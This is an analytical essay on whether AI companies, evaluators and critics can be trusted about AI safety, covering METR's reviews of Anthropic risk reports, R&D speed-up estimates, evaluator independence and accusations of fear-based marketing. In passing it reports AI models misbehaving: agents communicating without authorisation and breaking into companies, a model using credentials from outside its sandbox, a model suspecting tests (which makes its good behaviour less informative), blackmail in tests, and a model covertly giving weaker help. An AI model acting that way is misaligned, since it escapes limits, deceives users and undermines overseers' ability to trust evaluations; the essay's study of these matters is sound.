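Casar put similar questions to OpenAI about its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and neither company released the logs he had asked for. His office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) calls both replies insufficient, though it notes that OpenAI's reply revealed poor isolation of the agents and other security errors. In a public report on 26 August, OpenAI admitted that one of its teams had noticed the agents' unauthorised communication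 in late May but that the company had not escalated it, which was probably more embarrassing than the errors revealed in its reply.

Casar then used OpenAI's disclosures to press its rival Anthropic. He asked whether anyone there had noticed warning signs too, and whether the company would hold back large training runs as OpenAI had. A company that discloses more than it has to can make it harder for its competitors to stay silent, but it also gives critics more to quote.

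Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described the danger of AI differently to different audiences. In 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In May 2023 he testified under oath before a Senate subcommittee. Senator Richard Blumenthal read this sentence to him, suggested that he might have been thinking of jobs, and asked about his biggest nightmare. Altman talked about jobs. Gary Marcus, testifying beside him, pointed out that he hadn't named his worst fear, and Altman then said that the technology could cause significant harm to the world. Two weeks later he signed a public statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

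None of his answers to the Senate was false. Blumenthal had offered him an easier question, and he answered that instead. He may have thought that senators would take him less seriously if he talked about extinction. Bensinger suspected that the same worry led researchers to give lower estimates in public.

Ilya Sutskever's sworn and public statements about OpenAI's leadership contrast more sharply. In an October 2025 deposition in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he confirmed that in 2023 he had written a memo for board members accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Yet his farewell post in May 2024 expressed confidence in OpenAI under Altman's leadership. He could have changed his mind in between. But the deposition is better evidence of what he thought in 2023, because a witness can go to prison for lying under oath, while someone writing a farewell post mainly has to consider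 his friendships and exit agreement. The deposition concerns Altman's honesty rather than any technical result, so it isn't direct evidence of whether alignment was on track.

In a 2024 letter to senators, OpenAI described its 20% compute pledge as covering safety work across the company, though the pledge had been for aligning superintelligence. According to Semafor, OpenAI also has lawyers working on a share sale, so its prospectus should eventually allow a closer comparison with Anthropic's.

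### Contradictions, emphasis and separate authors

Anthropic contradicted itself twice about the cause of the break-ins, first when it corrected its July account and again in the letter to Congress. To its credit, the company explained in the correction what it had got wrong and why. OpenAI's two descriptions of its compute pledge also contradict each other, unless "superintelligence alignment" meant all safety work from the start.

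Most of the other differences are in emphasis. The risk factors, the founders' letter and the speech at Nasdaq could all be accurate, and so could Altman's blog post and his testimony. Readers will learn more about what a company's leaders believe from an essay with a number in it than from a risk factor. For facts about the company's models, the prospectus is often the better source, because the company can face heavy penalties for getting them wrong.

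Some differences probably arise because different people write the documents. Lawyers draft risk factors to protect the company in a lawsuit, while Leike wrote his essay to persuade other researchers, and neither had to match the other's wording. The letter to Congress may have a similar explanation. Some readers suspected that communications staff had played down the risk out of habit, which would fit Perez's quick correction. If so, nobody at Anthropic need have written something they didn't believe, but lawmakers still got the wrong account. Anthropic could guard against this by having the researchers who investigate an incident approve what it tells Congress about the cause.

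## Company safety findings checked by outside assessors

If a company says one thing to Congress and another on its website, at least one statement is wrong, but comparing them doesn't show how far the company's usual judgement is from the truth. A better comparison is with the findings of an outsider who examines the same model or data. If the outsider is competent, has enough access and has no stake in the answer, the difference shows how much the company's position slants its findings. Few assessors, if any, fully meet those conditions.

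Most of the comparisons so far come from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. It has repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

### METR's disputes with Anthropic's risk reports

METR's early reviews were fairly favourable. METR (2025) examined Anthropic's case that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and judged the redactions in the public version justified on balance. In its March *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR thought the evidence about Opus 4.6 was "generally clearly represented" but wanted more analysis in places. In May, however, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about models automating AI research. METR then updated its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic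 to make to the report.

In August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment to "low", according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has several steps:

- The models probably have no strong hidden capabilities.
- The misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm.
- Severe misalignment that runs through all of a model's behaviour, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
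- Monitoring and security would probably limit the damage from most of what remains.

Anthropic based the third step partly on its own alignment assessment of the models, including Claude Mythos 5. In September the company admitted that its audits had not indicated misalignment as severe as Mythos 5 showed in the summer's break-ins. This makes the assessment a weaker reason for confidence, but it doesn't refute the third step, because the model was reckless in a particular kind of exercise rather than everywhere.

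METR published its review of the misalignment argument in October. Mowshowitz sums it up as questioning the method but affirming that the risk was low. The agreement is only modest evidence because the check was light. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. From that alone, a reviewer can find a gap in the reasoning but can't easily find a test result that the company left out. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR made minor changes after hearing the company's comments but kept all its conclusions.

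### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The public and private versions differ most clearly on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In August the company told the public that the work was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that it seemed "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

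The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but Anthropic's scaling policy treats a doubling as a warning sign. If, for illustration, the true figure were equally likely to be anywhere from 1.47 to 2.47, there would be a 47% chance that it was above 2. A reader of the public version would not have known that the figure was so close to 2.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

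The public wording fits the pressure Karnofsky described to find that models fell short of thresholds, even though by August crossing a threshold no longer meant a pause. This is some evidence against his prediction that honesty would be easier once that changed. The wording could also be the result of bad editing, if somebody cut a hedged paragraph down to one confident clause. Anthropic gave METR the private version, which it would not have done if it were determined to hide the figure. If it had wanted to impress investors with its speed, it would have rounded the figure up.

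### METR's own measurement of the speed-up

METR also made its own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Most of the people who worked on the assessment judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before.

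The table shows METR's figures beside Anthropic's, as reported by Brinsa, Bot Mutiny and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The index in the table is Anthropic's version of a measure that combines scores from many tests.

| Estimate | What it compares | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in public, August | Research with and without AI's help | Less than 2 |
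| Anthropic in private, August | The same | Just under 2, plausibly more |
| Anthropic's document on its Haiku model | Recent and earlier growth in the index | About 1.7 |
| METR, main calculation | The same, with newer internal models added | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| METR, including other developers' models | The same | 1.4 |
| METR, overall judgement | Recent improvement on well-specified tasks and improvement from March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

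The rows measure somewhat different things, and METR's uncertainty is larger than any gap between its figures and Anthropic's. There is little sign that Anthropic's private estimates on this subject were slanted, though the company's public summary of them may have been.

The assessment also comes close to the test of giving people with no stake in a company the same access as its staff. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up. After seeing the internal data, most of the team agreed with what Anthropic's leaders had been saying since September. This supports the idea that the staff's alarm came from what they knew rather than what they stood to gain. Working among Anthropic's staff for eleven weeks might also have persuaded the team, but they had numbers to check the staff's opinions against. They were measuring the pace of research, though, and no outside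 team has yet made a similar assessment of the claim that alignment will be solved in time.

### What Anthropic removed, and why

METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether the findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. According to Mowshowitz, the missing material included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow research down again.

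Anthropic's reason is plausible, since an account of what had doubled its speed would help anyone trying to do the same. The redactions also protect its commercial lead. Either motive would lead Anthropic to remove the same passages, so readers can't tell from the redactions which mattered more.

As a result, readers rely on METR's testimony instead of Anthropic's. This is an improvement, because METR owns no shares in Anthropic, but readers still can't see the evidence themselves. METR says that much of the redacted material could be interpreted in several ways, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to put it together. Other experts might therefore have read it differently. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which might let lawmakers see the evidence without giving it to Anthropic's rivals.

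The number of redactions is a poor measure of a company's openness, because a company has nothing to redact if the assessor learned nothing secret. Anthropic removed nothing from METR's October review, over which it held a veto, but those reviewers had seen only one document. It removed a great deal from the November assessment, whose team had seen some of the company's most sensitive data.

Five days after METR published its report, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold, basing this on expected progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". By then, Ajeya Cotra had concluded from the report and the policy that the threshold "has already been crossed". Cotra works at METR but was not describing her own investigation.

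Either reading is defensible. The policy applies whether the speed-up is observed or expected, and a figure as low as 1.3 would not have surprised METR. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the overall pace had doubled, AI alone would have raised it to only about 1.8 times the old rate. But an admission based on expectations is more comfortable for Anthropic, because it leaves open whether the company had crossed the threshold in July and failed to notice.

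### Government tests, break-in exercises and report cards

The British government's AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic had rated as having a low risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that in Anthropic's tests with a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment), the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic disclosed that the model more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, and that this made its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

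AISI reported a similar problem in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). In 96% of cases, the model considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation. This is consistent with Anthropic's account, so AISI was not exposing something the company had denied. It does make Anthropic's 3.1% figure less reassuring, since the model may have behaved well only because it suspected a test. However, the model may have considered this possibility without believing it, and the two organisations used different scenarios.

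Outsiders have also found faults in the systems companies use to monitor their own models. METR's *Updates* list two exercises from 2026. In one, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and discovered several novel vulnerabilities. In the other, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research did much the same at OpenAI, with a similar result. These findings bear directly on the last step of Anthropic's risk argument, which relies on monitoring. They show that a few weeks of outside testing can find problems a company has missed. Fresh attackers often find such problems, so the findings don't show that the companies had exaggerated.

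Report cards cover more companies in less depth. The best known is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, in which a panel of outside experts grades companies on their policies and plans. In both 2025 editions, the highest overall grade was a C+, and no company scored above a D for existential safety, the category most relevant to controlling superintelligence. Low grades help the institute's campaign to restrict AI development. In 2023 it called for a six-month pause on training the strongest models, and in 2025 it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Using outside experts somewhat reduces the risk of bias, but the institute chooses the experts and decides what they grade.

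The grades also don't measure how aligned any model is. A company could produce an aligned model by luck despite a poor plan, or fail despite a good one because the problem turns out to be insoluble. The index is most useful as a correction when companies grade themselves against goals they chose because they could meet them.

### Who controls the access

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun giving six METR staff access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The main terms are these:

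| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | Amodei set a broad role: check safety practices, report incidents and help assess alignment | Each assessor works within a scope agreed with OpenAI |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto reports but can require narrow redactions | They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
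| Money | No payment, but Anthropic supplies equipment, workspace and free use of its models | METR refuses company money; Apollo Research favours payment for evaluators |
| Ending the arrangement | Anthropic controls the access | OpenAI controls the access |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own shares in a company they assess. Anthropic has also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators. But it still picks its evaluators, which include METR, the consultancy Accenture and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. It gives METR more access and broader rights to publish than the others.

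Amodei compared the arrangement to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can remove METR, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisors. This objection is sound. Removing METR would probably embarrass Anthropic, but that risk protects an assessor less than a law would, particularly when the assessor has bad news that the public hasn't heard.

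In an earlier voluntary assessment, in early 2026, METR examined the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that any participant could leave silently until it had approved the use of its private information. The published report would therefore have looked the same if a fifth company had joined, disliked its results and left.

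### Whether assessors drift towards the companies

Overseers often come to share the outlook of the firms they oversee, through friendships, the hope of a job or dependence on the firms for information. METR has described part of this problem in its own work, writing that its need for good working relationships affected the design of the exercise and smaller judgement calls, such as how hard it resisted redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions. Those are good reasons to omit a claim, but an assessor who applied them only to unflattering claims would still produce a report biased in the company's favour.

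Gyges adds that METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a research centre that also hosted some of those employees. He thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He also points out that METR had about 35 staff, while Anthropic has thousands, and that the free model access METR accepts is worth a great deal of money.

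Gyges's argument about METR's funding is weaker. He traces a link from investors in Anthropic through the funder Coefficient Giving to a programme at the RAND Corporation, which gave METR $10 million. He suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but says he can't prove it. METR also has many other donors, and by August 2026 it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, so a single grant of that size is unlikely to determine its verdicts.

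METR says it accepts no money from AI companies and no donations made by frontier company employees or at their direction, and that it discloses any conflicts it can't remove. It also states at the top of its reviews what rights the company had over the text. Apollo Research takes a different view of payment, arguing in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be fairly compensated, as they are in larger, established industries. Fees would let an assessor hire more people without relying on donors, but they would also make it dependent on keeping its customers. Medicine's experience with sponsored trials is a reason for caution about such fees.

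Rules about money don't cover everything an assessor might want from a company. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) examines the independence standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, a body for organisations that do this work. He finds that its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In his hypothetical example, a company offers an evaluator a job at four times the salary in the middle of an evaluation. A ban on recent or future employment would prevent that, but it would also exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best. He also worries that an evaluator may go easy on a company in order to be invited back, which no disclosure form would prevent.

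METR's published verdicts don't suggest that it has drifted far toward the views of the companies it assesses. In May it told Anthropic that a conclusion lacked support. In November, while its staff were working inside the company, it disputed the August report on a point that mattered to Anthropic's safety policy. Any drift would be harder to see in the claims METR chooses not to make and the redactions it chooses not to contest, because only METR and the companies know what those were.

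## Whether AI companies gain by warning about their own products

Outside assessors mainly guard against companies that make their models sound safer than they are. Many critics say the companies instead exaggerate the danger because fear is good for business. If the critics are right, a chief executive's warning serves the company's interests, and listeners should discount it as they would a reassurance.

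Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, separates three versions of the accusation before rejecting them all. In the hype version, a model that is clever enough to kill everyone must be clever enough for office work. In the distraction version, newspaper stories about extinction leave less room for plagiarism and water use. In the regulatory capture version, which he considers the most popular, fear leads governments to trust AI only to a few large, well-connected companies. The versions predict different things:

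| Version | Who should warn | When | What should follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Companies with a powerful product to sell | Around launches and share sales | More publicity, higher sales and a higher share price |
| Distraction | Companies under attack for present harms | When those harms are in the news | Less coverage of present harms and weaker rules about them, which protects sales |
| Regulatory capture | Large developers that keep their models closed | While lawmakers are drafting rules | Rules that hurt rivals more than the large developers, whose shares rise when the rules pass |

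### Danger as advertising

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made an early form of the hype argument in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He repeats John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer's regret over the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." Andreessen thinks this explains why some people who warn about AI keep building it. On this account they needn't be lying, since a person can feel real guilt and also enjoy the importance it implies.

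Anthropic's launch of its Mythos model fits the view that such warnings are hype fairly well. In April 2026 the company said Mythos was too dangerous to release to the public, partly because it was so good at getting past cyber defences. Fortune (2026) reported that the company put Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale in June. The Financial Times' *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* reports that Mythos got far more news coverage than other models released in 2026.

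But an accurate warning about a powerful model would get a lot of coverage too. InfoQ (2026) reported that Mythos had found 23,019 software issues by June, including 6,202 of high or critical severity. The AI researcher Yann LeCun dismissed the alarm as "BS from self-delusion", but cybersecurity firms using the model disagreed, according to The Times of India's *Meta's most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun*.

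Coincidences of timing are weaker evidence of a marketing motive than they seem. Quartz called the timing of a long essay by Dario Amodei in January 2026 "marketing-grade" because Anthropic updated its chatbot on the same day. But AI companies release updates often. If a company has product news on two out of five working days (an invented figure), an essay published on a random working day has a 40% chance of coinciding with product news.

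Warnings about misuse can double as advertising, but warnings about misalignment mostly can't, unless the company adds that its own models are better aligned than its rivals'. A company that says its model can find flaws in any software is describing an ability that customers will pay for. If it says the model may ignore instructions, it is describing a defect, which would presumably worry a business deciding whether to give an AI agent its passwords.

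Some of Amodei's harshest critics don't think the warnings help sales. LeCun called them "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine" in an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. The investor Gavin Baker complained that the warnings had turned the public against AI, fed opposition to data centres and made business harder for the whole industry. Both could be right about the public but wrong about corporate customers, because the statements that frighten people living near a data centre may impress those customers.

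### Distant risks and present harms

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in 2023 that talk of a superintelligence wiping out humanity diverted attention from imminent problems such as the exploitation of workers and the theft of data, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023). The argument has some force even if nobody plans the distraction, because legislators and reporters have limited time.

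Copyright is a useful test of whether warnings about extinction distract from present harms, since it is a present harm that could cost AI companies a lot of money. *Big AI to humanity* (Butterick, 2026) is by a lawyer who helped start the American lawsuits over training data. He finds extinction scenarios unhelpful because they don't point to realistic changes in policy. Yet he counts 142 copyright lawsuits over AI training in the United States, so years of warnings about extinction haven't stopped authors from suing. He also mentions that reporters had asked him whether AI companies had committed crimes against humanity, so in that instance fear of extinction led journalists to a copyright lawyer. None of this rules out distraction, because pressure over copyright might have been even greater without the warnings.

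The week before Jacob Coxon resigned, the US government filed a statement in one copyright case supporting the view that AI training is fair use. The filing helped the companies in a dispute over a present harm, but it came before the surge of public fear in September, so the surge can't have caused it.

Amodei's January essay covers job losses, the concentration of wealth and misuse by governments. These subjects reflect badly on the industry, so a leader who wanted to distract people would presumably avoid them. However, the five categories of risk that Quartz lists from the essay don't include copyright or water use. He may have thought these less serious, or a chief executive may find it easier to discuss harms that aren't the subject of lawsuits.

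### Rules that keep rivals out

Andreessen's main argument in 2023 compared AI regulation to Prohibition. He writes that sincere Baptists campaigned against alcohol because they thought it was ruining society, while bootleggers grew rich by selling it illegally. He casts people who truly fear AI as the Baptists. The bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if regulation created a cartel of approved AI companies, protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, and cites the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis to rein in the biggest banks. He says those banks are now much larger, though this doesn't show that the law made them grow.

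In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

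Safety rules can favour large companies because complying takes a smaller share of their revenue. If testing a model to a government's standard cost $20 million a year, a company taking in $65 billion a year would spend 0.03% of its revenue on testing, while a start-up taking in $100 million would spend 20%. Amodei responds that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones. In *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, Kahn (2026) reports that many of the rules Anthropic has backed exempt companies whose revenue or spending on training is below a certain level, or apply only to the most advanced models.

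Such exemptions largely resolve the complaint about start-ups, but they help less with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because a large company that releases one would still have to comply. If a rule required developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, no open-weight developer could comply, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

The strongest evidence for the regulatory capture argument therefore concerns open-weight models. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), the two companies compete fiercely for customers, but both have warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models and stand to benefit if governments scrutinise them more closely. In 2025, after Anthropic reported a cyberattack carried out largely by AI, Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation. The Decoder reported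 that LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to shut out open-source competitors.

Anthropic has also restricted would-be competitors directly. When Fable 5 detected a request for help developing frontier language models, it gave less effective help without telling the user. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible but kept it (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). Limiting such help might slow a dangerous race and would also protect Anthropic's lead.

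State legislation fits the regulatory capture explanation less well. In Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risk every six months, with public reports, and let the state's attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. OpenAI endorsed a weaker version without those provisions. A company that only wanted to burden its rivals would have little reason to prefer the bill that exposed it to more lawsuits, unless it expected to handle them better than its rivals could.

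LeCun has explained Amodei's motives in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In October 2026 he told Forlini that Amodei was "completely deluded", which implies that the warnings are sincere. In November he wrote, as quoted in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026), that Amodei had hyped dangers since GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, "so that open models would be made illegal". Anthropic says it never sought a ban. Someone could sincerely fear open models and also want control, but then the fear alone would explain the policy.

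The accusers have interests too. Andreessen and Sacks are venture capitalists, and strict rules could lower the value of start-ups they invest in. LeCun chairs an AI company, AMI Labs. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) says industry insiders and political groups helped spread the idea that AI safety is a corporate influence campaign.

### The forced withdrawal of June 2026

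If Anthropic hoped to use fear to get favourable treatment from the government, it failed in June 2026. Amazon's security team had told the White House about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. On 12 June, three days after the model's release, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including its own foreign staff. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the company had 90 minutes to pull its newest model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

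Anthropic's earlier warnings may have contributed to the export controls on Fable 5. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export controls*, a forum post its author calls low-confidence, suggests that the company was punished for alerting officials to the danger. It cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos on expert cybersecurity tasks (71% against 69%). OpenAI had been less alarming about its model and kept selling it. But Amazon's report was about Fable 5, and Anthropic was already on bad terms with Sacks, so the warnings are only one of several possible explanations.

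The withdrawal did some lasting harm. *Anthropic's Fable model is back* (Kahn, 2026) reports that customers learned they might lose an American model overnight, and that many businesses began to look for fallbacks, including open-source models. If Anthropic's aim was to suppress open models, the withdrawal worked against it by drawing attention to them. Even so, the company's annualized revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion by mid-August, so any damage to sales was smaller than the growth from other causes.

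When a warning hurts the company that issued it, the harm is good evidence of sincerity only if the speaker expected it. In April, Anthropic had little reason to expect that warnings about Mythos would lead to export controls. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Egan, 2026), written by a former legal adviser to the State Department, discusses the controls as unprecedented. By September, Anthropic knew that a frightened government could take its best products off the market. Amodei still called for the industry to slow down, weeks before Anthropic sold shares. His September warning is therefore better evidence of sincerity than Anthropic's April warnings.

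Amodei was less alarming when officials threatened a particular product. In calls with the administration before the order, he argued that Amazon had found a narrow bypass, not a full jailbreak. He may well have been right, since Anthropic said that GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities with the same prompt. But someone with an interest in selling the model would also warn about AI in general while offering reassurance about that model.

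The aftermath gives some support to the capture version. By early July, the government was reportedly working with leading AI companies on voluntary standards for releasing models. Anthropic was also developing a framework for rating jailbreaks with the government, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Large companies were helping write the rules they would have to follow, even though the first use of federal power had been against one of them. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is making AI more consolidated and less transparent, which could happen without anyone planning it.

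### The reply that the worry is old and widely shared

Alexander's first argument against all three versions is that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites AI Impacts' 2024 survey, in which more than half of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. He adds that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun for their work on deep learning, both began campaigning about the danger in 2023. Alexander says neither was affiliated with a major AI company, which isn't quite right, because Hinton left Google that year to speak out.

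The survey is strong evidence against the claim that companies invented the danger, but weaker evidence against Andreessen's theory, which already assumes that many sincere believers (the "Baptists") give cover to people who would profit from regulation (the "bootleggers"). The survey also asked researchers what they believed, while the accusation against the companies is partly about when they speak and which rules they ask for.

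Alexander also argues that the companies' leaders were worried about AI before they had anything to sell. Besides Amodei's early remarks about extinction, he cites a New Yorker account of OpenAI in 2017, when Page Hedley, an adviser Amodei had hired, proposed a coalition of AI companies that might eventually coordinate with an international body. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, couldn't see how this would help the company beat its competitors and kept returning to how to raise money and win. This suggests that Brockman, at least, didn't see safety warnings as an obvious commercial strategy. Someone who thinks the warnings are aimed at regulatory capture could answer that a cartel would also look like a coalition of leading companies.

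The early record makes it very unlikely that Amodei made up his fears to sell Claude, and several people with no reason to flatter him agree that his fears are sincere. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepts that the insiders believe what they say but sees no reason for anyone else to believe them. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, also concludes that Amodei and Clark "aren't faking it".

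A sincere, long-held belief can still benefit the person who holds it. Anthropic's reputation for caution has helped it recruit. Albergotti quotes the AI safety commentator Liron Shapira, who accepts that Anthropic's staff are genuinely concerned but says the company benefits from framing safety as a problem, and that its existence makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build AI. Amodei's interests may therefore help explain why a worried person, rather than one of the many unworried ones, ended up running a trillion-dollar company that presents itself as the careful one, but they don't explain why he is worried.

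Like a safety team asking for a budget, an AI company that warns about its own products does best if people think that AI is dangerous but that careful developers can manage it. Listeners should therefore be more suspicious of the claim that developers can manage the danger than of the claim that the danger exists.

Alexander also argues that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". The events of June support him, since no sensible company would plan to market a product by having the government remove it. But companies sometimes pursue foolish strategies, and a strategy that looks foolish after one bad month can still succeed over several years. His argument is most convincing against a deliberate plot. It has little bearing on an unplanned habit in which leaders repeat the sincere warnings that are well received and drop the ones that aren't.

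### Tests designed to persuade policymakers

Safety researchers sometimes choose experiments partly for their effect on an audience. A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the company's blackmail tests was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people" (reprinted in Willison, 2026).

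This is the most direct evidence that Anthropic staff have tried to make a danger vivid, though it comes from one unnamed person. It doesn't mean they faked anything. Policymakers who have never thought about misalignment may ignore a table of error rates but remember a story about blackmail, so a researcher who sincerely thinks the danger is serious has good reason to look for such a story.

A vivid result can come from a long search. Suppose researchers try 100 scenarios, and a model has a 1% chance of doing something shocking, such as blackmail, in each. There is a 63% chance that at least one scenario produces a shocking result, even though the model behaves well 99% of the time. The result would still prove that the model is capable of such behavior, which matters if millions of people use it. But a senator couldn't tell from that result how often to expect the behavior. For that, researchers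 would have to publish every scenario they tried, including those in which the model behaved well.

The blackmail tests later helped Anthropic in a different way, when Jan Leike cited the newer models' near-zero blackmail rate as evidence that alignment was becoming more solvable. The tests had been chosen because they would alarm people, and they were no more representative of the models' behaviour when used to reassure them. The break-ins of summer 2026 are more informative for lawmakers, because they harmed real companies and nobody chose them for their effect on an audience.

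## The funding, audiences and missions of outside critics

Critics outside AI companies who say alignment is off track get their income mostly from donations, grants and readers. They have no AI products to sell, but their income could still depend on people being alarmed about AI.

### Who pays for the warnings

Three American nonprofits do much of the organised warning about superintelligence. MIRI's staff gave by far the highest risk estimates in Bensinger's 2021 survey. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published the 2023 statement on extinction that Sam Altman signed. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wants a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Their own announcements, Open Philanthropy's grants database and the FTX bankruptcy account for these large gifts:

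| Organisation | Large gifts and grants |
|---|---|
| MIRI | $7.7 million over two years from Open Philanthropy (2020); cryptocurrency worth $15.6 million from an anonymous donor and $4.4 million from Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum (2021) |
| CAIS | About $9 million in general support from Open Philanthropy (2022 and 2023); $6.5 million from the crypto exchange FTX before it collapsed (2022) |
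| FLI | $10 million from Elon Musk (2015); cryptocurrency from Buterin, worth about $665 million at the time (2021) |

Except for FLI's windfall, these sums are small by the industry's standards. In December 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million, which is about 47 minutes of revenue for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate.

Two funders matter far more than the rest. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, mainly distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of FLI who helped create Skype, gives largely through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which offered to match the first $1.6 million of MIRI's fundraiser.

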